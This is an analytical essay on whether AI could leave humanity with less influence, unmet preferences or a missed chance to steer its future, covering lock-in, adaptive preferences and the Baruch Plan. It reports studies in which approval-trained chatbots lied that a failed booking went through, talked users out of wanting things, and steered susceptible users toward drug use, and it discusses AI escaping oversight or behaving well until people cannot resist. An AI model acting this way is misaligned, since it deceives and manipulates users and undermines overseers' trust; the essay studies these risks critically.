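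People's ratings are a poor guide to whether this has happened. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got more approval than average. Approval fell below average when users seemed to have acted against their values, but people who had adopted false beliefs continued to approve. This is a problem for developers, who often train assistants using a model that predicts which answers people will prefer. The researchers tested one such model on 360 invented prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies, and found that selecting the answers it ranked highest had little effect on how common such replies were.

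Disempowerment potential also rose in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. The rise roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models, but it was gradual, and the study couldn't establish a cause. Different people may have started leaving ratings, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems.

The severity ratings are also fairly rough. More than 95% of the model's judgments fell within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so the model could still confuse moderate cases with severe ones. The study covers one company's product and couldn't track the same person across conversations.

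On whether people have less influence, the study's biggest gap is that it has no baseline for these rates. People also get confirmation of their suspicions and advice to leave their partners from friends, horoscopes and internet forums. Without knowing how often that happens, nobody can tell whether chatbot users have less influence over their lives than they otherwise would, let alone unusually little.

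The study also contains very little about the most powerful people. Politicians use chatbots too, and Sharma and colleagues cite an analysis suggesting that British members of parliament use them to write speeches. Rulers have always been at risk from flatterers, and Claude most often distorted beliefs by agreeing with what users already thought. A ruler who relied on such a system for all his information might understand very little of what he commanded, so the general might not get what he wanted even if his AI systems obeyed every order.

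## Would people's preferences go unmet?

The general might be generous. His subjects would have no say in how he ruled, but they could have good food, safe streets and work they enjoyed. Garfinkel's second replacement for the warning, the preference version, is about what people get rather than who decides. On this version, the danger is that unusually many of future people's preferences will go unmet.

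Garfinkel treats being dissatisfied and having unmet preferences as the same thing, and the two usually go together. But philosophers normally count a preference as satisfied when the world is as the person wants it to be, whatever she feels. If a woman wants her brother to survive a war, her preference is satisfied if he survives, even if she doesn't find out for months. If he dies and she receives a forged letter saying he is well, her preference is unmet even though the letter makes her feel better.

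AI systems trained to please people can cause the same kind of false relief. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model on the approval of simulated users. In one task, the user wanted a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to rate the model lower for admitting this, so it learned to tell them that the booking had gone through, which pleased them even though they had no ticket.

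The distinction also helps us decide whether people in the Matrix would have any reason to mind being there if they never found out. An office worker who wants to design bridges that people will really cross has an unmet preference, because there are no bridges. If he only wants the experience of a busy and respected career, he has what he wants.

### Satisfaction without influence, and the reverse

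In a 2026 essay on what a good future under superintelligence would be, the economist Jakub Growiec considers an extreme case in which people get what they want but have no influence. He expects an AI that surpassed people in every important respect to take control of the decisions that shape civilisation. He thinks the only good outcome would then be for the AI to pursue humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, introduced this term in 2004 for roughly what people would agree they want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. The AI would keep improving its understanding of what people would want under those conditions, and provide it. People could not vote the AI out, but they might get more of what they want than any earlier generation did.

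Growiec doubts that a system in control of humanity's future would fully satisfy people's preferences. He can't imagine a concrete way for this to happen, and he suspects that staying in control is part of what humanity wants. If he is right, at least one important wish would go unmet for as long as the system was in charge.

He admits he can't prove this, and his evidence is fairly weak. He infers that people want control from the way they try to survive, gather resources and invent things. But these are useful for almost any goal, as he says himself, so they don't show that people want control for its own sake. Airline passengers, for example, are happy to let someone else fly the plane, though they would probably feel differently if they couldn't choose whether to board.

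People can also have plenty of influence and dislike the result. Suppose every family in a city can improve its child's chances of getting into university by paying for a tutor. If they all do this but the number of places stays the same, the children are tired, the parents are poorer, and nobody's chances have improved. Similarly, Growiec points out that most individuals are cautious about risk, but humanity tries out nearly every dangerous technology it invents. On a smaller scale, Sharma and colleagues describe someone who values deep friendships, understands her situation and acts on her values, but still lacks such friends because the people around her have other priorities or live too far away.

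But influence gives people a way to correct what they dislike. Americans banned alcohol by constitutional amendment in 1919, disliked many of the consequences, and repealed the ban in 1933. If a superintelligence had imposed the ban, they would have had to hope that it noticed their unhappiness and cared. So even someone who cares only about satisfying people's preferences has a reason to want people to keep some control.

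### Whose preferences?

Garfinkel's version concerns whether future people's preferences about their own world are met. Many people who worry about AI seem to worry instead that the future will go against what people want for it now. Because values change between generations, these two tests will often have different results.

In *The Age of Em* (2016), which Garfinkel calls the most serious attempt to describe a possible future in detail, Robin Hanson imagines an economy run by "ems", computer emulations of human brains. Employers make huge numbers of copies of the few hundred most productive people, and the copies work most of their waking hours for wages close to the cost of running them. Garfinkel notes that most people today would not endorse many features of this world. But Hanson expects the ems to be fairly content, partly because employers would copy people who like working. This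 future may therefore be quite good by the ems' preferences even though it is bad by those of people today.

A future can also satisfy earlier people's preferences and be bad for the people living in it. The founders of a strict religious settlement might get the community they wanted for their great-grandchildren, who hate it and can't leave. If we count the founders' wishes, this outcome is a success.

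Whether future people will be dissatisfied depends on their own preferences. But if we judge a future only by those preferences, the standard is too easy to meet, since a future could satisfy everyone in it by containing only people who are easy to satisfy. In Hanson's world, for example, nobody has to change an em's mind, because the economy makes more of the ems who already like it there.

### Changing the wish instead of the world

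Existing people's preferences can change to fit the world too. In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster took this as his model in *Sour Grapes* (1983), where he used the term "adaptive preferences" for wants that shrink to fit what is available without people noticing or directing the change. He distinguished this from deliberate "character planning", as when a Stoic trains himself to want less.

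Elster asked how we should judge the Industrial Revolution if people had been content with narrow lives because they expected nothing else, and industry had then raised their hopes faster than their incomes. They would have had more goods but also more unmet wishes. By a simple count of unmet wishes, they would have become worse off, but Elster thought that we also have to ask how they came to have those wishes.

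Counting the share of a person's wishes that are met can be badly misleading. Suppose someone has ten wishes and four are met, so she scores 40%. An AI companion then leads her to give up all ten and adopt five easy ones, such as finishing a puzzle each day. All five are met, so she scores 100%, though nothing else in her life has changed.

| Wishes counted | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The ones she has at the time | 4 of 10 (40%) | 5 of 5 (100%) |
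| Her original ten | 4 of 10 (40%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |

Counting the number of satisfied wishes instead of the percentage doesn't help, because an AI could give her hundreds of trivial wishes and satisfy them. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined an addictive drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong desire for another dose every morning. The drug is free and always available, so the desire is satisfied every day, but hardly anyone would think this improves the addict's life.

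The booking chatbot sometimes did something similar. Besides lying about the ticket, it learned to ask questions such as whether the user really wanted to go to New York in this weather. If the user stops wanting to go, they no longer have an unmet preference for a ticket.

AI systems other than booking systems can have this incentive too. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the usual mathematical model of an AI system's choices so that the way a person evaluates those choices can change, and the system can cause the change. In one of its examples, an AI can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories, which he doesn't want. Exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist who does want them. Each exposure is worth −100 by his original preferences and +100 by his new ones, so three exposures total −300 by the original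 preferences and +300 by the new ones.

| Preferences used | First | Second | Third | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's at the start | −100 | −100 | −100 | −300 |
| Bob's at each moment | −100 | +100 | +100 | +100 |
| Bob's at the end | +100 | +100 | +100 | +300 |

If leaving Bob alone scores zero, a system that adds up his approval at each moment will convert him once it plans at least three steps ahead, even if it has no wish to deceive anyone. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for cases where a person has only two possible states and can't return to the first. If the second state allows higher long-run average approval, a system that plans far enough ahead will have an incentive to move the person there. They argue that recommendation systems trained to maximise engagement over time pursue something close to this objective.

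Making such systems short-sighted removes some of these incentives but creates others. Clickbait, for example, gets a click immediately and loses the user's trust only later, so a system that considers only the next step will always choose it.

### Do real systems change what people want?

Williams and colleagues found that their model learned to manipulate users even when only 2% of them were susceptible. In conversations that resembled therapy, it used background information to identify gullible or dependent users and encouraged them in harmful behaviour such as drug use, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity often didn't detect this. But other language models played the users, and the researchers designed some of them to reward bad advice, so the experiment shows that this kind of training can produce manipulation, not how often it does.

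*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence about real people. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults were asked to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers altered the model's internal workings to make its behaviour more or less relationship-seeking, and assigned participants to the versions at random. In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points.

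Participants nevertheless became more attached. The relationship-seeking AIs made them sadder when conversations ended and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, but a month of use brought no discernible benefit to their psychological or social health. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a separation between "wanting" and "liking". For the preference version, it means that a person can get more of what she wants while enjoying it less.

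The effects were modest, and a growing taste for chatbots is a much smaller change than a change in someone's deepest values. Still, a few minutes a day changed what people wanted within a month, and the researchers had no commercial reason to maximize the effect.

### Which preferences should count?

Ignoring preferences that a system has tampered with, perhaps by using the ones people had before they encountered it, gives the right answer for Bob. But people also change their minds for good reasons, and a system that served only their original wishes would hold them to ones they had outgrown, which could make them miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. An AI that serves this ambition encourages him until he becomes one. He then finds that he hates being one, but the AI keeps encouraging him.

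Another option is to use informed preferences, meaning what someone would want if she understood the relevant facts and reasoned well. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) presents this as an improvement on the preferences people reveal by their behaviour, which can be harmful to them, concern how other people should live, or have adapted to injustice. It works well for the missing ticket, since a customer who knew the facts would not be satisfied. It works less well for preferences that have adapted to injustice, because a woman who grew up never expecting to be allowed a profession may know all about law and medicine and still not want to practise either. Somebody also has to work out what she would want if she were better informed, and if that is an AI she can't check, she has no protection against its mistakes.

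One could instead count only preferences that people have formed freely, which is closest to Elster's concern, but people form all their preferences under some influence. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews a large amount of evidence for this. People like a medical treatment better when a doctor describes it in terms of survival rather than mortality, even though the odds are the same. They often value an option more after choosing it. Schools and public health campaigns try to change what people want, and few people object to campaigns against smoking.

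So the test has to separate good influence from bad, which can't be done from the numbers alone. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same mathematical structure as Bob's can make the influence seem desirable. For example, a child might hate reading lessons until she can read and then be very glad of them. Kanwal and Tran propose, among other conditions, that people should endorse changes in their values on reflection, and that these changes should rest on good evidence and be protected from manipulation. Requiring good evidence helps with Bob, because his new beliefs are false, but it helps less when an AI changes someone's ambitions without telling her anything untrue.

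Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which preferences to serve and find problems with all of them. The most cautious rule allows a system to act only if every version of the person, before and after any change, would consider the result at least as good as if the system had done nothing. In Bob's case, the system could only leave him alone. The rule would also forbid the reading lessons if the child's earlier self objected strongly enough.

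Preferences can still serve as a standard despite these problems. People often help friends whose wants are changing, without a theory of which wants count. But a high score on that standard means much less when the system that satisfies people's preferences also shapes them, just as a government's landslide victory means less when it owns all the newspapers.

### The benevolent master

Suppose all this could be solved, and an AI satisfied people's considered preferences without manipulating anyone. The philosopher Philip Pettit has an argument that something would still be missing. He defends the republican idea of freedom as non-domination, which holds that a person is unfree if someone else has the power to interfere arbitrarily in her choices, even if that power is never used. One of his examples is Nora, in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Her husband dotes on her and lets her do nearly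 anything she likes, but the law and customs of the time allowed him to stop her whenever he wanted.

*Digital Domination* (2025), which applies republican ideas to AI, quotes Pettit's view that freedom requires open doors and also "that there be no doorkeeper who can close a door". His argument builds on Isaiah Berlin's point about adaptive preferences. Berlin observed that if freedom meant only that nothing frustrates your desires, a prisoner could free himself by ceasing to want to leave. Pettit adds that if freedom meant only that nobody interferes with you, the prisoner could free himself by charming the jailer into unlocking the cell. He thinks both conclusions are absurd, because in either case the prisoner is still at the jailer's mercy.

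In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) applies this to superintelligence and concludes that even a perfectly benevolent one would dominate people who couldn't effectively contest its decisions. To contest a decision, people have to be able to tell when it is arbitrary, but they may not be able to follow the reasoning of a system far more capable than they are. Central banks also know more than most of the people they affect, but legislators can monitor them and take back their powers. Rost thinks that better institutions might limit how much such a system governs, but that existing theories of government can't solve the problem of permanent domination by a more capable agent.

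Critics of Pettit, including the political philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, reply that freedom depends on how likely interference is. If Nora's husband will almost certainly never stop her, she is almost as free as if he couldn't. This seems reasonable where people have good evidence about the master's character. With a superintelligence, people would have to rely on its past behaviour to judge how likely it was to interfere, and that would be poor evidence if it had reasons to behave well only until people could no longer resist it.

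Pettit's argument shows that the preference version is incomplete, because someone can be dominated and have no unmet preferences. If she minds being dominated, that counts as one unmet preference, but a system could remove that preference by soothing her, without making her any less dominated.

### Unusually unmet, compared with what?

The preference version, like the influence version, depends on what "unusually" is measured against, which Garfinkel doesn't say. By historical standards, a future would have to be very bad to leave people's preferences unusually unmet. Nearly all parents want their children to live, and in many past societies close to half of all children died before growing up. In a future where people have healthy children but dull lives and no political power, that wish would be met far more often than in most of history. But that future might still leave many preferences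 unmet compared with rich countries today, or with what people could have had if AI had gone well.

Surveys of life satisfaction are of limited use for this comparison because they go back only to about the 1940s and measure how people feel about their lives. The Gallup World Poll asks people to place themselves on a ladder from 0 to 10, where the top is the best possible life *for them*, so someone who can't imagine a much better life may put herself near the top. In 2024 Eric Galbraith and colleagues published a survey of small-scale communities at 19 sites around the world, many with very little money, and found an average life satisfaction of 6.8 out of 10, similar to that of some rich countries. Close families and familiar surroundings matter a lot, so these people may really have good lives, but we can't tell from the score alone whether they do or whether they have modest expectations.

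The surveys do show that people don't fully adapt to terrible circumstances. In recent years Finland has averaged more than 7 on the ladder and Afghanistan less than 2. An unexpected fall in life satisfaction after the spread of AI would therefore be good evidence that something was wrong. A rise would be harder to interpret, especially if people spent much of the day with systems trained on their approval.

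It would help to track a few things that almost everyone wants and can't easily be talked out of wanting, such as freedom from severe pain and the survival of their children. Researchers could measure these without asking people how satisfied they are, and compare some of the results with estimates for earlier centuries. But such measures leave out most of what people disagree about, including how much they should be able to decide for themselves.

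## Could humanity miss its chance to take control?

If no generation has ever chosen the long-run future, it's hard to see how the next one could lose control of it. The missed-chance version avoids this problem because it assumes that no earlier generation made that choice. Garfinkel suggests that people who "mess up on AI" may miss a rare opportunity to coordinate and lock things in. The opportunity is rare only because earlier generations didn't have it.

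But the same history gives little reason to think the opportunity exists. People who hold this view have to explain what would let this generation, or one soon after it, take control when no earlier one has. They also have to explain why AI might make people miss the chance, and why another wouldn't come later.

### The Choice Transition

The Choice Transition is an attempt to describe what taking control would involve. After it, deliberate steering would decide which new forces get to shape history. *On the emergence of history's reins* sets two conditions. Whoever is steering must be able to stop outside forces from displacing them, and must understand and control whatever grows out of their own activities. A world government that could defeat any rebel army would fail the second condition if its own secret police gradually came to run it.

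Social media arose without this kind of steering. Companies built it to attract users and advertisers, and it changed politics in many countries before anyone had decided whether it should. After a Choice Transition, someone would have foreseen such a change and accepted, altered or prevented it.

Steering of this kind doesn't require great power over nature. A pre-industrial civilisation could in principle have gone through a Choice Transition if its ideology had been robust enough to let it understand and steer its people, even though it would still have been vulnerable to droughts and floods. A Choice Transition also allows new forces to keep appearing afterwards, as long as those in control understand and accept these forces before they have much influence.

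*On the emergence of history's reins* guesses that a Choice Transition is very likely to happen eventually, and that nobody is likely ever to reverse it. An event that can't be undone needs to happen only once, so even a small chance adds up over time. If the chance were 1% per century, the transition would have about a 63% chance of happening within 10,000 years. But the chance per century might shrink, since foresight and coordination may never catch up with a world that keeps getting more complicated. And a group that had the power to block every rival could still fail to use that power well.

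AI could bring the transition closer by helping people predict the effects of their choices and reach agreements. It could also concentrate power, which makes coordination easier because fewer people have to agree. Rulers today have to rely on deputies they can't fully trust, but AI might let a small group manage a whole country in detail. A more welcome possibility is that AI becomes so good at finding out what voters want, and at holding leaders to it, that voters willingly give elected leaders more power.

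But AI could also make steering harder. Today a company can afford to treat its workers well or give money to an orchestra, partly because its competitors can't easily expand to take all its customers, and partly because those competitors have owners and employees with consciences. Companies run by AI might have neither limitation. Competition between them could drive out anyone who used resources for anything except efficiency and growth, including those trying to steer. *On the emergence of history's reins* suggests that this would likely only delay a Choice Transition, because the AI systems would probably still be working for people, who could eventually agree to stop competing. That argument fails if too many of the systems escape meaningful oversight.

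If AI also automates research, the world might go quickly from having nobody who can steer the future to having somebody who can steer it very well. Some people could complete a Choice Transition before most others understood what was happening. Humanity would miss its chance if competition never stopped, or if it stopped but a dictator or an AI system made the choices.

### How competition might stop

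Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a future that competition pushes in a direction almost no one would have chosen. He thinks a world government, strong multilateral coordination or a strong defensive advantage could prevent it.

A world government could ban practices that help one group outcompete another but that hardly anyone wants to see spread. Such a government might form voluntarily. Governments already often imitate one another, for example in their rules on human cloning, and Hanson has argued that national elites may gradually merge into something like a world government. But international bodies can seldom force states to do anything. The International Atomic Energy Agency can offer help with civilian nuclear power and withhold it from countries that seem to be building bombs, but it has no army to stop them.

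A world government could also come about through conquest. Assadi points out that the industrial revolution took Britain from about 1% of the world's economic output to about 15%. He suggests that a similar acceleration might take a country from 15%, roughly the share of China or the United States, to about 95%. His figure looks too high. Britain's rise from 1% to 15% required its output to grow about 17 times as much as everyone else's combined, and the same relative growth would take a country from 15% to about 76%. That would still be an enormous lead, but a much poorer country with nuclear weapons could probably deter an invasion. A reliable defence against nuclear missiles might therefore do more to make conquest possible than any amount of wealth.

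No state has ever ruled the whole world, and one that did might not last. If the Earth remains habitable for another billion years, a world government that lasted a million years would have ruled for a thousandth of that time.

Under strong multilateral coordination, states or other groups would restrain competition without anyone ruling over them. Assadi borrows an example from Elinor Ostrom, who won a Nobel prize for studying how communities manage shared resources. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, risked overfishing. They limited the number of licences, divided the sea into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each day they moved along by one spot so that everyone got a turn at the good ones, and they enforced the system themselves.

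Countries find this harder than fishers do, even when a deal would benefit all of them. Suppose two countries dispute a territory worth 100 to each. The first has a 60% chance of winning a war over it, and each would suffer losses worth 10 from fighting. On average, war gives the first country 60 − 10 = 50 and the second 40 − 10 = 30, so any division that gives the first between 50 and 70 is better for both than fighting. But if each country believes it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects 60 from a war, and no division of 100 can give them both that much. They may be unable to correct the mistake, because a country can lose its military strengths by revealing them.

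Even if the countries agree on the odds, they may not trust each other to keep the deal. The first could use the territory it receives to grow stronger, then come back for the rest. Technology might help with both problems. *On the emergence of history's reins* describes AI negotiators that would receive each side's secrets, work out a fair bargain, and then be deleted. Assadi discusses treaties that require countries to deposit large sums in advance and forfeit them if they cheat, as well as "treaty bots" that rivals would build together to enforce an agreement.

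He also describes a good reason to be wary of such machines. In 2015 a programming competition called the Underhanded C Contest asked entrants to write software for inspecting nuclear warheads under a disarmament treaty. The software had to look legitimate to expert judges who read the code, but secretly let a country get credit for dismantling fake warheads. The winning program altered how much of the data it analysed, so that an object with very little nuclear material could pass as a warhead. AI will probably make software like this easier both to write and to detect, and Assadi thinks it is too early to be very confident that future technology will favour honesty.

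A strong defensive advantage would make agreement unnecessary, because groups could ignore their rivals without being conquered. Before ships could reach the Andaman Islands, in the Indian Ocean, the people there could go on hunting and gathering no matter what farmers on the mainland did. Distance might eventually offer similar protection in space, because in tens of billions of years the expansion of the universe will carry groups of galaxies too far apart to affect one another. Until then, a civilisation that wanted this protection would have to compete successfully without losing the values it meant to protect.

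### How likely is it that nothing stops it?

Assadi tries to set a lower bound on the probability of an evolutionary future. He multiplies the chance of no world government by the chance of no strong coordination if there is no world government, and then by the chance of no strong defensive advantage if there is neither a world government nor strong coordination.

He gives no estimates of his own. For example, if the three chances are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the bound is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.21. The table shows the bound for someone who is equally confident about each of the three, assuming each time that the earlier ones haven't appeared.

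| Confidence that each will be present | Chance that each is absent | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 12.5% |
| 60% | 0.40 | 6.4% |
| 70% | 0.30 | 2.7% |
| 78.5% | 0.215 | 1.0% |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.1% |

Getting the bound below 1% therefore takes about 78% confidence in each condition. Assadi concludes that people need a specific set of highly confident beliefs to dismiss an evolutionary future. That conclusion is a bit strong, because 78% isn't extreme confidence, and someone who is more than 99% sure of a single condition needs no view about the others. But it would be hard to justify even 78% confidence in strong coordination in a world that had already failed to form a government, let alone 99% confidence in any of the conditions.

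The conditions also affect one another, which makes the later numbers hard to guess. If no world government has formed because countries are easy to defend, a strong defensive advantage is more likely. If none has formed because governments distrust one another, strong coordination is less likely.

The calculation depends most heavily on the assumption that competition will prevail if all three conditions are absent. Assadi says it is difficult to see how humanity could prevent an evolutionary future without any of them, but such a future might still not occur. Competition might remain too weak to decide much, especially if people stay rich enough to afford practices that put them at a disadvantage. It might also happen to push in a direction that many people would have chosen, which Assadi's definition wouldn't count as an evolutionary future. If competition had an 80% chance of producing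 an evolutionary future when all three conditions were absent, their absence would contribute 0.21 × 0.8 = 0.168 in the example above, and 21% would no longer be a lower bound.

Assadi notes that his bound ignores the chance that humanity dies out, or that uncontrolled AI systems seize power, before an evolutionary future can happen. If that chance were 10%, he would multiply 0.21 by 0.9 to get 0.189. The risk of these disasters makes an evolutionary future less likely without making humanity any more likely to choose its future.

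On the other hand, the true probability could be higher than the bound. A world government might not know how its policies would turn out in 500 years, or it might break up. Assadi's three conditions also all deal with competition, but Garfinkel thinks random drift can prevent people from choosing the future too. For example, even if nobody can conquer a community, its members' grandchildren may want something different.

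### Making a choice last

People who wanted to determine the future have always had to rely on successors. Founders die, their documents need interpreting, and later generations care about other things. Americans still argue about what the Second Amendment's right to keep and bear arms was meant to cover.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and lock-in*, argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could remove these limits. AGI is, roughly, AI that can do almost all human work more cheaply or better than people can. Finnveden and colleagues think AGI would make it technologically feasible to preserve detailed specifications of many different values and to build institutions that would competently pursue them for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

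One reason is that digital information needn't decay. Suppose each stored copy of a yes-or-no instruction has a 1% chance of flipping in any year. A single copy would last about a century on average. With three copies, and a yearly check that resets them all to the majority value, the instruction is lost only if at least two flip in the same year. The chance of that is about 1 in 3,400 each year. With nine copies, at least five would have to flip, and the chance falls to about 1 in 82 million. This works only if the errors are independent. A flaw that all the copies share, or a saboteur who can reach all of them, could change every copy at once.

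Even with an accurate record, somebody has to apply it to situations its writers never imagined. An AI system could preserve both the founders' text and an understanding of what they wanted. It has no natural lifespan, and people could store copies of it in different places and reset it to an earlier state if its goals drifted. An institution could even start up an old, unaltered copy and ask whether it approved of a proposed change.

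An AI system's goals might change as it learns. If it stored its goals separately from everything else it knew, it could learn about the world without changing them. But Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, so new experiences can shift them, and the same might be true of AGI. Resetting the system would restore its old values but also erase whatever it had learned. An institution that kept doing this could end up applying its founders' values badly, because it would understand the world little better than they did.

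Outside threats are another problem. As van der Merwe and Stafforini explain in *Future Matters*, their newsletter on existential risk, the argument assumes that a significant fraction of the world's powers would agree to set up such an institution and give it the means to defend itself. AGI could make an agreement last, but those powers would still have to reach one, or someone would have to impose it on everyone else.

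Assadi would say humanity chose its future if some group of humans, at some point, decided what goals to give the AGIs. This is a much weaker standard than collective control, because the group could be just a dozen people, and a lock-in can last a trillion years without humanity as a whole having had any say in it.

### Has anyone ever locked anything in?

In a 2018 conference talk, *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, Garfinkel doubted that AI would soon lead to lock-in. He accepted that some past decisions have lasted for centuries and the major religions for thousands of years. But he could find very few such cases, and fewer still in which people could have predicted which choice would turn out well. He thought truly irreversible decisions about AI were probably unlikely soon, even if progress was quite rapid.

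He also pointed out that a technology can transform the world without giving anyone a good way to influence the result. He imagined an Englishman in 1780 who wanted "this industry thing" to go well and hoped to have a lasting effect on the world of today. It isn't clear that the man could have done much. He could have joined the campaign against the slave trade a few years later, but he wouldn't have learned from that how to steer industrialisation.

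The philosopher William MacAskill is more confident. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, published by the research organisation Forethought in 2025, he argues that it's "fairly likely" that events in our lifetimes will allow people to have lasting effects on the future. A process is path-dependent if its outcome depends on its earlier course, as when a country keeps driving on the left because it started out that way. MacAskill denies that preventing human extinction is the only way to have a predictable effect on the very distant future, though many people think it is.

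Extinction shows that some outcomes are permanent, but not how much a surviving civilisation can lock in. The historical record is weaker evidence against lock-in than Garfinkel's talk suggests. Past attempts to fix values and institutions depended on people who died and on successors who disagreed with them. If AI removed those causes of change, we could infer little about how long new institutions could last from the fact that earlier ones rarely did.

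Better memory doesn't solve the separate problem of choosing what to lock in. MacAskill's follow-up essay, *How to Make the Future Better*, also from Forethought, moves from whether people could influence the long-run future to how they might do it, but he stresses that the actions he lists are only potential ones at this stage. So Garfinkel may have been too pessimistic about whether lock-in is possible, but right that people would struggle to know what to do with the opportunity.

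Nobody has yet made an obviously irreversible decision about AI, so MacAskill's forecast has held up for eight years. That isn't much reassurance, because the forecast covers whole lifetimes, and a decision might be irreversible long before anyone could tell.

### The Baruch Plan

Garfinkel uses the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy as an example of what a missed opportunity might look like. In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and it had very few. A committee under the senior diplomat Dean Acheson and a panel of advisers under David Lilienthal had worked out how to keep other countries from building their own. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer supplied many of the ideas.

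They proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium and thorium and run every plant that could produce material for bombs. Countries could use atomic energy for less dangerous purposes under licence. Inspectors wouldn't have to work out whether a government meant to use a dangerous plant peacefully, because any government that had one would be breaking the rules. If a country seized the plants on its territory, the others would know at once and have some time to respond before it could build a bomb.

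President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the proposal, and Baruch made it stricter. On 14 June 1946 he told the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission that violators must face swift and certain punishment, and that no country should be able to use its Security Council veto to escape it. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once an adequate control system was working.

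Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed almost the opposite order. Countries would first agree to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and would work out the controls later. The Soviet Union refused to give up its veto. It also objected to giving sweeping powers over part of its economy to an authority in which the United States and its friends would have a majority. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to inspectors and give up its own project while the Americans still had bombs and knew how to make more. The Americans feared that under Gromyko's plan they would disarm and then have no way to check what the Soviet Union was doing.

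This was the kind of commitment problem Assadi describes. Whoever moved first would have to trust the other to follow, and neither would take the risk. On 30 December the commission approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan couldn't work without Soviet agreement, so the vote achieved very little. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, and by the mid-1980s the world had more than 60,000 nuclear warheads.

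The plan probably never had much chance. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, and Soviet spies had already obtained details of the American design. The first Soviet reactor started up on 25 December 1946, five days before the vote. The historian David Holloway argues in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that Stalin would have wanted his own bomb even if the Americans had been more open with him. Barton Bernstein, also a historian, concluded that neither government was prepared to take the risks the other required. Acheson objected at the time to Baruch's demands about the veto. A plan without them might have offended the Soviet Union less, but the two governments would still have disagreed over who should disarm first.

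Some people thought the United States should use its temporary advantage to force the Soviet Union to accept international control. In the late 1940s, the philosopher Bertrand Russell, later a famous campaigner for nuclear disarmament, suggested threatening the Soviets with war if they refused. In Assadi's terms, that would have moved the world from attempted coordination towards conquest, and it might have started the war that international control was meant to prevent.

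The Baruch Plan was a missed chance only in a modest sense. Nobody knows how likely it was to succeed, but the chance was perhaps 5% or less. Even if it had succeeded, it would have put only atomic energy under international control, not humanity's long-run trajectory as a whole. It might have given governments an institution to build on, but it might also have collapsed in the first serious crisis.

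Its failure didn't end the effort to control nuclear weapons, either. Governments used a second chance to pursue a more limited goal through the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968. Today only nine countries have the bomb.

### A first and last chance?

A comment under *A thought on how we describe existential risks from misaligned AI* proposes a version of the worry in which people have never really controlled where history goes, and AI soon will, whatever they do. Influencing how AI takes over would therefore be "our first and last opportunity" to have a say.

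History gives some support to this claim, but only to the word "first", since "last" depends on AI taking control and keeping it. If AI systems work for many competing companies and governments, none of which can steer the world, people might be able to reach an agreement later. Even then, as Assadi describes, competition can change what people value or who holds power, so those who eventually get to choose might want very different things from people today. For people who care about present values, the first chance could therefore be the last useful one, even if someone else gets another.

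The commenter admits that the stronger claim must be less likely than the claim that AI is one opportunity among several. But they suggest that people could be justified in "wagering" most work on AI risk on the stronger claim, and should act as though this is the last chance, because their actions matter far more if it is.

Some invented numbers show how the wager works. Suppose a project would make humanity one percentage point more likely to take its present chance. If there are no more chances, the project raises the probability that humanity ever succeeds by one point. If there will be three more, each with a 50% chance of success, the project matters only if all three fail, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. In that case, the project raises the probability that humanity ever succeeds by only an eighth of a point.

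Suppose there is a 20% probability that this is the last chance. That possibility contributes 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 points to the expected benefit of the project, and the possibility of a later chance contributes 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.1. So two-thirds of the expected benefit comes from the last-chance possibility, even though it is probably false. If the benefits in each case stay the same, it contributes more than half whenever its probability is above about 11%.

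The wager's reasoning is sound so far, but the result depends heavily on how much people could achieve in each case. If AI is about to take control for good, events may move too fast for most projects to have much effect. If the project worked only half as well in that case, the last-chance possibility would need a probability above 20%, rather than 11%, to contribute more than half of the benefit.

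The wager is also useful only if it changes what people should do. Some work, such as finding ways for governments to verify one another's promises, would help whether or not there are later chances. But someone who expected more chances might try to keep as many options open as possible, while someone convinced that this was the last one might race to build the most powerful AI and lock in its goals before a rival could. If two rivals both raced for this reason, they would have less time to reach an agreement and more reason to distrust each other. They could also eliminate later chances that might otherwise have come.

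## Would a future people chose be better than one nobody chose?

Garfinkel qualified the missed-chance version by saying that failing to take control of the future is bad only if the people who could have taken it would have chosen something better than the default. It is doubtful that most past generations would have.

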